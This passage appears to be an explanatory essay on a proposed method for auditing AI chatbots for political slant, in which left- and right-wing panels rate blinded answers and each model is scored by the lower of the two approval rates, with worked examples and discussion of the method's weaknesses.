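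1. An arbiter recruits a left-wing panel and a right-wing panel of 1,000 people each.
2. Each panel submits 100 questions. The arbiter removes only those that break rules both panels have accepted.
3. The panels agree that a gap of more than 10 points in approval will count as a slant, and that a gap under 5 points will not.
4. The models answer all 200 questions, and the arbiter hides their names.
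5. Both panels mark each answer as acceptable or not. A model's score is the lower of the two approval rates.

| Model | Left panel | Right panel | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 40% | 60% | 40 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| C | 75% | 55% | 65% | 55 |

Models A and B have the same average, but the right-wing panel rejected most of A's answers. A's popularity on the left makes up for that in the average but not under the lower-of-two rule, so A ranks well below B under that rule.

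The rule also changes what a lab gains by improving its model. If A's maker won over another 10% of the left-wing panel, A's average would rise to 65% but its score would stay at 40. Winning over another 10% of the right-wing panel would raise the score to 50.

Model C is a harder case because it has the highest average but ranks below B under the lower-of-two rule. Someone who wants to satisfy as many people as possible should prefer C. The lower-of-two rule is better suited to finding a source of information that both sides can accept. A report should give both approval rates so that readers can apply their own rule.

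It also matters that each side writes half the questions. Suppose the right-wing panel accepted 50% of A's answers to the left's questions and 30% of A's answers to the right's questions. If the left had written all the questions, A would have scored 50 instead of 40.

The lower-of-two rule also needs many ratings, because chance usually pushes one panel's result down. If 60% of each side truly approved of a model, its score would average about 57 with 100 independent ratings per side and about 59 with 1,000. Every model should therefore get the same number of ratings.

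### How a joint test could go wrong

Because the lower-of-two rule measures approval rather than accuracy, it can reward a vague answer over an accurate one. Asked whether the climate is warming, a model might give an accurate answer that wins approval from 90% of the left and 45% of the right, or a vague one that wins 60% from each. The vague answer would score higher, 60% to 45%. Stray and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by choosing questions about values. They also expect each side to object to the other's misleading arguments, which would push models towards the truth, but they say researchers still have to test this.

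Approval from both sides fails as a check when both believe the same falsehood or find it convenient. Two parties that both voted for a failed policy might approve of an answer that overstates its success. A joint test therefore needs a separate fact-check, and an answer that fails it should not count as approved, even if both sides like it.

Two panels can also leave out everyone else. On abortion, Stray and colleagues grouped people who wanted it legal in all cases with those who wanted it legal in most. Most of their participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions across the four issues they saw. The researchers suggest identifying the sides from public opinion instead, so that any like-minded group above a certain size gets a place. With four places and 1,000 people, a group of 250 would qualify. But under a lowest-score rule, each extra group gets a veto, so answers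 that avoid offending every group might contain very little.

Partisans could use that veto deliberately. Suppose a quarter of the right-wing panellists who approve of model B pretend not to. B's approval on the right falls from 60% to 45%, and its score falls by 15 points, while its average across the two sides falls by only 7.5. The participants in Stray and colleagues' study had little reason to do this, but panellists would have one if an audit affected government contracts. Hiding the models' names helps, unless panellists recognise a model by its style. The arbiter could also mix in some answers written by people and look for panellists who reject everything.

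The researchers whom Isch and colleagues interviewed advised picking opponents who are open-minded and willing to learn. Such people are more likely to finish a joint test, but they may not represent the voters who distrust chatbots most. It would help to have small teams of open-minded opponents agree on the rules, and large random samples from each side supply the questions and rate the answers.
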